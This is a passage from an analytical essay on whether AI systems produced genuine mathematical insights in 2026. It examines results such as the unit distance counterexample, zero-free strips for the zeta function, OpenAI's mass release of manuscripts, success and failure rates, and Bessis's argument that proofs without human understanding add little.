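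The whole numbers of such a field form a grid in a space of 2*d* dimensions, where 2*d* is the degree. The construction keeps the grid points in a bounded region and projects them onto a plane. The fields have a special property that keeps a step of length 1 in the plane from being long in the other dimensions, so most steps stay inside the region. In the end there are at most *A*<sup>*d*</sup> points, and each has on average at least *B*<sup>*d*</sup> partners, where *A* and *B* are constants greater than 1. Since *n* is at most *A*<sup>*d*</sup>, the number of partners is at least *n*<sup>δ</sup>, with

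δ = log *B* / log *A*

This requires fields of higher and higher degree whose grids do not thin out too quickly. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build such fields.

The original proof gave no value for δ. The nine mathematicians' version gives about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, tightened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014. By June, *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) had used a computer search to choose Sawin's parameters and improved the exponent again, though its author is not a specialist in algebraic number theory. These improvements show that people understood the argument well enough to rework it, and that the model's version was far from the best available.

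### How hard the idea was to have

Alon and colleagues found precedents for almost every part of the proof. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about crowded classes, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split all the way up an infinite tower of fields. Coding theorists had long used such towers, but for problems that were already high-dimensional. The new idea, according to the nine mathematicians, is to let the degree grow without limit in this setting to answer a question about the plane.

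Sawin, one of the nine, explains why this step was unattractive, though it may sound small. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one larger field and take more and more of its points. This gives the same kind of bound whichever field one picks, so the calculation gives no reason to expect a higher degree to help. The advantage appears only when the size of the region stays fixed and the degree goes to infinity.

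Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had tried and failed to find a counterexample using number fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but he regarded that as "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He called the result really impressive, said he would accept it for any journal, and warned that it is always tempting to declare a finished proof obvious. He thought AI might have an edge because it can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without becoming overwhelmed. Tsimerman had no stated tie to OpenAI at the time, but in July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, he announced that he was going to work there, according to Quanta Magazine.

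Timothy Gowers, who would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, was more guarded about what it showed. He had at first misheard the news as a proof of Erdős's conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

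Gowers then suggested measuring how hard a proof is to find by the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the experts then need time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*, because without the hints they could work through all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This hint is only one bit, but it is valuable because Gowers had thought about the problem a little and had never considered that the conjecture might be false. Another hint, which Sawin supplied, would be to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers admitted that he was speculating wildly, but guessed that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof on Erdős's related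 distinct distances problem.

Gowers's measure is a better test than asking whether the parts of a proof already existed, because nearly every proof turns out to have existing parts once someone traces them. His measure also allows for degrees and treats people and machines alike. By his estimate, the modest version of the objection has some force here, because experts could have reached the model's result with a few words of advice.

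Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, went further. She believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's solution. But she added that without the model's proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble them or to look. That is a large concession, because choosing where to look is part of having an idea. Arul Shankar, who read the abridged record of the model's reasoning, noted that the model had spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture, although the prevailing opinion was that it was true. He gave the most generous assessment in the paper, crediting the model with "original ingenious ideas".

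Daniel Litt compared the solution to Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Both solved well-known problems with fairly short, clever arguments, and mathematicians count them among the best ideas of recent decades. If a short list of hints disqualifies the model's solution as a new idea, it may well disqualify these two proofs too.

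### Sums and products

An idea, as opposed to a single theorem, should be useful elsewhere. The first sign of this came within days. The sum-product conjecture is about how many different sums and how many different products can be made from pairs of numbers in a set of *n* numbers. The numbers from 1 to *n* have only 2*n* − 1 different sums but a great many products, while the first *n* powers of two have few products and many sums. Erdős conjectured in the 1970s that for any set, at least one of the two counts must be about *n*², up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of *n*.

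Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed sets of *n* real numbers whose pairs have at most *n*<sup>2−*c*</sup> distinct sums and at most *n*<sup>2−*c*</sup> distinct products, for a small constant *c*. They estimate their argument can give *c* of about 0.00000087. Earlier mathematicians had multiplied the members of a short geometric progression by those of an interval, which lowers both counts only slightly. The new construction does the same in a number field of high degree, where the counterpart of the geometric progression is much denser. The degree grows with the size of the set, so the conjecture may still be true for whole numbers.

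The four mathematicians say that the unit distance result inspired them to try fields of large degree. They wrote the paper themselves and came up with nearly all of its ideas, using GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board. The model suggested one lemma, which replaced a more complicated theorem. In July, *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) described an agent that had produced its own disproofs, although the mathematicians' disproof had been public for weeks by then.

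OpenAI lists four other papers that followed from the unit distance result, including one on how long a computer needs to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart. The sum-product paper borrowed the idea behind the result, which counts against the view that the model produced a theorem but no idea. Thomas Wolf's standard for a breakthrough in mathematics is a link between unrelated fields that opens up a new area of research. The result makes such a link, but it is less clear whether it has opened up a new area. When Thomas Bloom asked himself whether people now understood discrete geometry better, he gave only "a moderated yes". He thought that some specialists would be disappointed, because the counterexample brought no new geometric tools of the kind that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

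### No zeros beyond seven-eighths

Gowers was relieved because the result was a counterexample. Problem 1196 had already been an exception, since the model proved a general statement there, and a much bigger exception came in the autumn.

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + …, which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers *s*. The points where it equals zero determine how evenly the primes are spaced. Apart from some well-understood ones, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part of *s* is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that these all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Before 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region along the strip's edge whose width shrinks towards zero further up, and not in any inner strip of fixed width, however thin.

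One of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, which rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. As a result, the number of primes up to *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly *x*<sup>7/8</sup>. When *x* is 10<sup>16</sup>, that is about 10<sup>14</sup>, compared with about 10<sup>8</sup> under the full Riemann hypothesis. The theorem also covers a large family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions, and OpenAI's files include a Lean version of both statements, according to *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026).

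*Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) uses cubic theta functions, which number theorists have studied for decades, over the number field formed by adding √−3 to the rational numbers. The argument first excludes zeros with real part greater than 11/12, then modifies the average used to get that bound and lowers it to 7/8.

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the paper presenting this result describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, though it also proves a new sieve (a technique for counting the numbers left after others are removed). They quote one reader's verdict on the originality, "nothing much", adding a question mark. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had ever imagined proving so strong a partial result "without also getting RH", meaning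 the Riemann hypothesis.

These views are compatible, since one concerns the method and the other the conclusion. Together they weaken the objection. Specialists knew both existing methods, or at least could have looked them up, and they still thought a result like this would come only with a proof of the whole hypothesis. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the theorem had seemed "complete science fiction". Specialists were wrong about how far existing methods could go, so the fact that a proof combines known techniques is little evidence that it was easy to find.

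Other papers built on the argument before the end of October. *Improved zero-free half-planes* moves the boundary below 7/8 by varying the argument's parameters, and *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extends the argument to other number fields. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). It superseded the strip as a result about the zeta function, but it doesn't affect whether the October proof contained a new idea.

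At least one leading number theorist saw a new idea in an earlier AI result about the same zeros. In August, an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude raised the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the centre line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). James Maynard of the University of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Anthropic stressed how much the work owed to earlier research, but a proof can also contain a new idea, as proofs written by people often do.

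### A few tricks in the bag

Roman Sauer found one of his techniques in OpenAI's October papers. The technique replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat at close range, with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of moving systems. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. Both papers reappeared in the solutions to problems 207 and 335 on OpenAI's list, two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart.

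In Proofs and Prompts, Sauer called the model's solutions "deeply creative", though they reused a trick Sauer had invented. Sauer recalled a common saying that mathematicians "only have a few tricks in their bag" and apply them again and again. Sauer had done so with this trick and had been surprised several times by how well it worked. If reusing a trick in an unexpected place is creative when its inventor does it, it seems creative when a model does it too.

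Henry Yuen had a similar experience with one of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August. In 2016, Yuen had proved a weaker version of a theorem about repeated quantum games, and the stronger version had remained one of Yuen's favourite problems. The model's proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that it then uses techniques that are "probably known, in some collective fashion," to specialists in two other branches of mathematics. A technique known only collectively may not be available to any one person who needs it. Applying it to the right problem takes real work, and models are unusually well placed to do it.

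The objection holds for building theories, but not if it means that AI has produced only theorems or only easy combinations. In May, François Charton of AxiomMath, a start-up that uses AI in mathematical research, told Physics World that "theory building is completely out of reach right now". Bloom told the magazine that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, one of the most abstract parts of mathematics. None of the proofs of problem 1196, the unit distance counterexample or the zero-free strip introduces a framework that changes the questions mathematicians ask, the way the new geometries of the nineteenth century did. In Boden's terms, models had combined and explored ideas at the highest level but had shown at most a hint of transformation.

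Even this version may not last. Charton and Bloom spoke before the results of the summer and autumn. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. The value of a new framework also becomes clear slowly, as other mathematicians find uses for it, so if a model had invented a good one in the autumn of 2026, few people could have known by December.

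## How important the results are and how many attempts failed

A list of open problems that a model has solved rarely includes how much each one mattered or how many others the model tried without success. These answers are therefore harder to score than they seem, although a new framework may take mathematicians years to judge.

A public wiki has tracked AI's contributions to the Erdős problems since around the start of 2026. Terence Tao warned on the wiki that the problems vary in difficulty by orders of magnitude, and that it can take an expert's search of the literature to tell the hard ones from those that nobody has seriously tried. He also warned, there and again in his July lecture, that failures go unreported. *From Solvers to Research* counted the wiki's entries up to 30 June 2026 and found more for formal proofs, for people and AI working together and for literature searches than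 for AI working alone.

The spread in difficulty is partly deliberate. Thomas Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear away many of the obscure problems on his site and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems", according to Quanta Magazine (2026). MICDE's *Scientific Challenge Atlas* reports that the site marked 555 of its 1,217 problems as solved by 24 July. That total gives the unit distance problem the same weight as problem 397, which two AI systems solved over the winter. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

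### Seven hundred problems in a week

Google DeepMind reported its failures in unusual detail. From 2 to 9 December 2025, it ran the agent Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems still marked as open, and the agent's checker kept 212 of the answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians judged 12 of these too ambiguous to grade and found that 137 of the other 200 were fundamentally flawed. Feng and colleagues emphasized these figures on Tao's advice.

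Of the 63 correct answers, 50 were to questions that Erdős had not meant to ask, and these answers were often trivial. Most of these mismatches arose because a term had more than one accepted meaning, but sometimes Erdős had misstated the problem himself. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75 as worded on the site, which had copied the wording from one of his papers. Outside experts then realized that the paper's wording was wrong.

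That left 13 answers, of which eight were already in the literature and five seemed new. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the five have since become four, so presumably nine were already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* objects to treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the figure mixes proofs with solutions found in the literature and relies on the site's "open" labels being correct. Four out of 700, or about 0.6%, is a better figure for new solutions.

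Feng and colleagues thought that none of the original five solutions would have made a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of an exercise for graduate students. They gave the most credit to the solution of problem 1051, which mathematicians and AI later generalized in a paper.

A mathematician who tried 700 open problems in a week would also fail at nearly all of them, so the low success rate doesn't count heavily against Aletheia. The 137 wrong answers count more, because they had all passed Aletheia's own checker and somebody had to read each one.

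A formal proof avoids most of that reading. In May, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus searched for Lean proofs of all 353 Erdős problems whose statements were then available in an open-source collection. It resolved nine, or 2.5%, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. That rate is about four times Aletheia's, but the two sets of problems were different. Lean would not have caught the 50 Aletheia answers that were correct but addressed the wrong question.

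The *Scientific Challenge Atlas* puts the cost of the May effort at a few hundred dollars per problem, but AlphaProof Nexus reports such costs only for attempts that succeeded. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the real cost of each solved problem was about 39 times higher. *h1* (2026), which describes a newer system, uses the same convention for comparison. All 16 of that system's attempts at problem 125 ended in software timeouts, so the cost of a success there is undefined, although the attempts presumably cost something.

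The same research group also collected a much larger set of problems. It took 2,649 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number patterns, and had Google's Gemini pick 500 that were interesting but not famous. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test based on 492 of those, cautions that most have probably received little attention. Nearly half concern sequences whose catalogue entries have no links or references, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures. A system could therefore solve dozens of them without answering a question that anyone but its proposer had considered.

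### Ten results for about $2,000

The ten problems in OpenAI's announcement of 1 August 2026 clearly mattered to specialists, but OpenAI chose them after it had the results. The company said that nobody had made progress on any problem's main result for at least ten years. An internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, produced the arguments, and people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. Every argument has a Lean certificate.

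One of the results concerns groups, which are collections of operations, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone. A group is sofic if one can imitate any finite part of it, as accurately as one likes, by shuffling a finite set of objects. Mathematicians had proved many theorems about sofic groups without knowing whether every group was sofic. The model constructed one that is not, so those theorems do not cover all groups.

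Another result answers a question about colouring. If every pair of points in a set is joined by a line in one of *k* colours, a large enough set must contain a triangle whose sides all have the same colour. Six points are enough with two colours, and 17 with three. In problem 183, Erdős asked how fast the number of points needed grows as *k* increases. Earlier lower bounds grew exponentially, like a fixed number multiplied by itself *k* times. The model's lower bound eventually exceeds every bound of that kind.

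The model also settled a conjecture of Eugène Ehrhart about convex shapes drawn on a grid. Suppose a shape has only one grid point inside it, and that point is the shape's centre of mass. In the plane, the shape's area can be at most 4.5 grid squares, and one triangle reaches that limit. Ehrhart conjectured that the limit in *n* dimensions is

(*n* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup> / *n*!

and the model determined the maximum in every dimension.

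These questions are hard to dismiss as neglected, because specialists had worked on them for a long time. Credit is disputed, however. Liu reports that researchers in the field said key ideas may have come from their own unpublished work.

The low cost attracted much attention. OpenAI said the tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) would cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for its Sol model. The company referred to the "total number of tokens" for "these problems", so the figure probably covers all ten, or about $200 each. It does not seem to include the manuscripts, the Lean proofs or any problems the model failed to solve.

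A commenter at Understanding AI wrote that month that Noam Brown of OpenAI had mentioned unsuccessful attempts, including at the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The commenter guessed, with little evidence, that OpenAI had succeeded on at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried. If so, it tried at least 200 problems. At $200 each, they would have cost at least $40,000, which is still cheap for ten results of this quality.

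### The release of 6 October

Two months later, OpenAI did publish the number of problems it had given an unreleased model, which was about 4,000. It released 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. It said a single agent had produced almost all the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), which quotes Scientific American.

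According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems tried. At the time, 42% of the results, or about 156, had a complete Lean certificate. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

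OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a wrong sign in one, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. The company also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Liu, who helped develop the proof-checking program OSVerify, reports that it found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, though a mistake in a long proof is often easy to fix.

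An error like the wrong sign could affect more than one result, because some of the papers depend on others. One of the most striking results concerns equations built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, but the same question about solutions in fractions remained open. The model's 62-page proof that no algorithm can do this for fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, so a gap in either of them would leave a gap in this proof too.

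Some of the results are very important. Aaronson, who called the day of the release one of the biggest in mathematical history, singled out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Computer scientists had long known that, if this conjecture is true, a standard method of finding approximate solutions is about the best possible for many optimization problems, and finding even slightly better approximations would be as hard as finding exact solutions. Another result shows that a program with very little memory gains essentially nothing from tossing coins. Hardly anyone doubted this, but a group of researchers had been trying to prove it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the zero-free strip for the Riemann zeta function would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers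 challenge its closed model* (2026).

A result can be important to mathematicians without being of practical use. One paper gives a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies and is one of the most widely used calculations in computing. The standard method takes time proportional to *n* log *n* for *n* measurements, and nobody had beaten that since the 1960s. The new method replaces log *n* with log *n* raised to a power that Aaronson gives as about 0.9999999999999. He does not expect anyone to use it soon, and he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. He also thinks people who harp on this don't understand how mathematics progresses. That criticism is fair, since the barrier was important because people had failed to break it.

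OpenAI disclosed much less about how it got the results. Outsiders could not use the model. The company published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues object to calling these compressed summaries "reasoning traces". OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but that average leaves out failed attempts. If each failure also took three hours, the total would be about 32 hours per result. Leech and colleagues note that the zero-free strip did not come from the standard procedure, and they suspect that it took far more computing.

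An independent group of leading mathematicians had advised OpenAI on how to publish. The group had also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, but OpenAI did not agree.

### Does a 9% success rate mean guessing?

A model that solves 372 of 4,000 problems has failed at more than 90% of them. A sceptic could conclude that it was guessing and that OpenAI published the lucky guesses.

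This argument doesn't work for proofs, though it would for a multiple-choice test with 11 options, where guessing gives a score of about 9%. A model that guessed whether each conjecture was true would be right about half the time, but it would have no proofs. Even a short formal proof has thousands of characters, and nearly every string of that length fails Lean's check, so the expected number of successes in 4,000 random attempts is practically zero.

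Some of the model's work surely consists of trying a great many approaches, most of them bad, and having a checker pick out the few that work. A better version of the argument attributes the results to this process. But mathematicians also try many bad approaches, so the useful comparison is how many attempts it takes to find a good one. Three hours of computing is enough time for a fair number of attempts but not for a blind search. Luck helps most with counterexamples, where one good find is enough, and Leech and colleagues count only 78 of these among the 372 results (21%).

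The suspicion is more reasonable for the results without a Lean certificate. A model that writes thousands of plausible manuscripts will produce some with errors that are hard to spot, and more of them as it makes more attempts. A cautious reader could therefore start with the roughly 156 results that had complete certificates, about 4% of the problems.

The low success rate shows that the model was unreliable. Somebody who gave it one hard problem should have expected it to fail, and nobody could predict from the published figures which problems it would solve. This matters much more to a mathematician who wants help with a particular question than to a company that can try 4,000 questions and check the answers by computer.

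Comparing rates across projects is close to meaningless unless the problems are equally hard. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-source system, run without guidance on about 3,800 open problems taken from research papers, solved about 200, or roughly 5%. That is more than half of OpenAI's rate, but it doesn't show that the system was more than half as good at mathematics. Researchers often end a paper with questions they had no time for, and few of those are as hard as the Unique Games Conjecture. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the later, lower rate need not mean that the company's models had become worse.

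### Navier–Stokes and matrix multiplication

OpenAI's most expensive result addressed a single problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it can if an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Slashdot, the company used about 10,000 agents working together and spent millions of dollars on computing. The proof's Lean certificate is about 230,000 lines long.

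The importance of this result depends on the force. Liu writes that experts expected the forced version to be much easier than the unforced one and find it less interesting. The official description of the Millennium Prize Problem allows a force in the versions that require a proof of breakdown. This probably explains why TechSpot counted five remaining Millennium problems in October, while Liu did not count this one as solved. Liu also reports disputes over credit and over whether the Lean statement captures the informal problem. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a proof of blowup without a force, which they made with a great deal of help from AI. It comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but they had not released the numerical part when Liu wrote.

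OpenAI's model settled a central question in the theory of algorithms, the exponent of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows by the school method takes about *n*³ steps, so its exponent is 3. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the final answer to be 2. In October, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. In November, it released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

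### Rating significance in advance

Once a problem is solved, people may revise their view of how much it mattered. Epoch AI tried to prevent this with FrontierMath: Open Problems, whose contributors rate each problem before any AI system solves it. The problems come from mathematicians who would like to see them solved, and an editorial board reviews them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced the first 14 problems, gives an example from each of the four tiers:

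- *Moderately interesting:* build networks that improve a bound in Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that includes the triangle-colouring question.
- *Solid result:* find an explicit family of surfaces of a certain kind with as many singular points as one likes, in a number system where 3 equals 0.
- *Major advance:* find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular set of symmetries, known as M<sub>23</sub>. It is the last of the 26 "sporadic" groups for which nobody has such a polynomial.
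- *Breakthrough:* give an algorithm that decides whether one can untie a knot by letting the string pass through itself exactly once.

Contributors also estimated how many mathematicians had seriously tried each problem, with answers from 2–4 up to 50–100. They guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it, and their answers ranged from about a week to ten years. Many said these time estimates might be no better than noise. The tiers are also matters of opinion. Bloom, who sits on the editorial board, expects every mathematician to wonder why some problems were included, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

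Epoch AI also wrote down in advance what would make a solution less impressive, including a person supplying the main concept, an overlooked earlier result that provides most of the solution, and a huge computer search. It said it would not mark down a solution for adapting known results in new ways. Setting these criteria in advance is a sensible way to stop both sides from changing their standards after seeing a result.

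GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think showed little promise on the first 14 problems. They could generally solve easier versions with known answers, but sometimes gave up after identifying the real problem as open. According to the comment at Understanding AI, by August the benchmark had 50 problems and AI systems had solved three, mostly less interesting ones. These results help correct the impression given by that month's announcements, although the autumn's models were stronger. The benchmark also could not have included the Unique Games Conjecture, because a program has to check each answer.

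### The hundred most-discussed problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 2 December, gives the broadest count. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

This count avoids the main weakness of a company's own list, because no AI developer picked the problems and the 68 still open stay in the total whether or not a model has tried them. The comparison with earlier decades is also useful because it uses the same kind of problem to measure people's progress before AI and progress since.

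Mentions are a rough measure of importance, though. Papers mention the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture so often partly because many theorems assume them, which is a sign of importance. But papers also mention a problem more often if it is old, has a memorable name or belongs to a large field. A question that matters more to a small group of specialists may have no name to search for.

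A result on a famous problem can also leave the most important part unsolved. The Jacobian conjecture is that a polynomial map, which uses polynomials to send each point of a space to another point, can be reversed if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The determinant measures how much the map stretches volumes around each point. In July, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions, which also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension. Another proof checker, Isabelle, verified it within a day. According to Liu, however, experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still unsolved. It would therefore be misleading to count the conjecture as either solved or unsolved in a tally of famous problems.

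djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the past decade. OpenAI's October release has almost the same proportion, at 21%. In May, it had been reasonable for Timothy Gowers to take comfort from the fact that the unit distance result was a counterexample, but by December that no longer set AI's results apart from people's.

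## Whether a proof without human understanding is an insight

The number of solved problems doesn't show how many people understand the proofs. If Altman used "insights" to mean people's understanding of why things are true, a theorem is only a sign that somebody has had an insight, and a machine could prove any number of theorems without giving anyone a new insight.

William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, gave the best-known version of this view. "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding," he wrote. "Not theorems, by themselves." David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, applied this view to AI in *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026). He warned that AI could wreck mathematics as a profession while hardly affecting what matters in it.

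### Bessis's argument and its weak points

Bessis starts from Thurston's claim that mathematics exists to improve how people think. Many mathematicians disagree. The paper *As Thurston Says* examines the habit of settling such questions by quoting famous mathematicians. It reviews evidence that mathematicians' opinions about mathematical practice are diverse and unstable, and finds that they conflict over what proofs are for. Bessis concedes that some colleagues think the whole point of mathematics is to solve unsolved problems, and that his own view is only an opinion. This disagreement has limited bearing on scoring the forecast, because "insight" can mean understanding whether or not understanding is the purpose of mathematics.

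He then argues that proving a hard theorem used to be a reliable sign of new understanding. Proofs are so difficult for people that they usually have to invent new concepts to find them, so anyone who settled a big conjecture had almost certainly had a real idea. He gives an example from his own career. In a paper on an obscure branch of algebra, the main theorem was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions. He later made his reputation by using one of those definitions to settle a classical conjecture. He calls the David who settled the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

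Proof was never a perfect sign of understanding, as Bessis admits. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken relied on a computer to work through the cases in their proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Understanding can also come before proof, and the standard example is Thurston. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recall that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn criticized one of his major theorems in 1993 because he had announced a great insight without complete proofs. They thought this could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Definitions are not always the hard part either. The Erdős–Sós conjecture took six decades to prove, although anyone can learn its definitions in a few minutes.

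Bessis's most important claim for AI is that a model can now reach the theorem without the concepts. Bessis relied on Daniel Litt's reading of the machine solutions to the first round of First Proof. Litt found that their main ideas were often completely unclear, and that the models seldom invented useful terms or objects as human authors do. That description fits many AI proofs from the spring of 2026, but not the best ones. The proof of problem 1196 and the unit distance counterexample, both from that spring, gave specialists ideas they later used elsewhere.

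Bessis argues that a proof nobody understands adds nothing to the body of mathematics, even if it is correct. His example is a formal proof in Lean, about 200,000 lines long, of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, which the startup Math Inc. produced with AI in early 2026. Volunteers maintain Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics in which every definition is meant to be general and reusable. They could not simply add Math Inc.'s code to it because the code offered nothing that other proofs could build on. Bessis expected formal mathematics to split into Mathlib and a second layer of correct but incomprehensible results, which he suggested calling "Mathslop".

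Knowing that a statement is true is often useful even without knowing why, so "nothing" is too strong. Bessis himself allows that proofs without human understanding may have "significant residual value", but they don't give people a method to use on the next problem.

An insight in Bessis's sense need not be novel. Just after he came up with what felt like his one stroke of genius, he found that it was essentially equivalent to a construction already known in a distant branch of mathematics. He still regards the moment when he saw the connection as the high point of his career. Altman, however, forecast insights that would also be novel.

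### The Riemann hypothesis

In the same essay, Bessis imagined that within a year an AI company would spend a few billion dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and produce a two-million-line Lean proof. He said he didn't expect exactly this to happen. Seven months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of about 17 million lines that he had made with Claude.

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, all zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, except for some that are well understood. In effect, this means the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula for estimating their number gives about 78,628, or 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that point can't be more than about 550, and for larger numbers *x* the limit grows only a little faster than √*x*. Mathematicians had checked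 this for enormous ranges of numbers, but they had no guarantee that the error would stay within the limit beyond them.

Alpöge published the code and a four-page note, but no paper. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the note describes the argument in fragments and traces it to a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a similar problem. That problem is to limit how many solutions an equation can have in a number system with finitely many elements. Stepanov's method uses a polynomial that is zero many times at every solution, as *x*³ is zero three times at 0. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution counts *m* times, there can be at most *D*/*m* solutions.

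It isn't obvious what "zero many times over" could mean for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function belonging to one group of symmetries into a function belonging to another group. The chain's length grows in proportion to the square root of the length of the sum over primes.

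If a person had thought of this proof, mathematicians would call it an insight without hesitation. Thurston defined progress by what happens in human minds, so the proof would not count as an insight on his view, but Altman's sentence was about what "systems" can figure out. Under Gowers's rule for joint authorship, Claude would surely qualify as a co-author.

It is less clear how much Alpöge contributed. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes Quanta Magazine's description of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, in contrast to OpenAI's mostly single-prompt results in October. This makes it hard to count the proof as an autonomous result. But Alpöge also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

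### What the checkers confirmed

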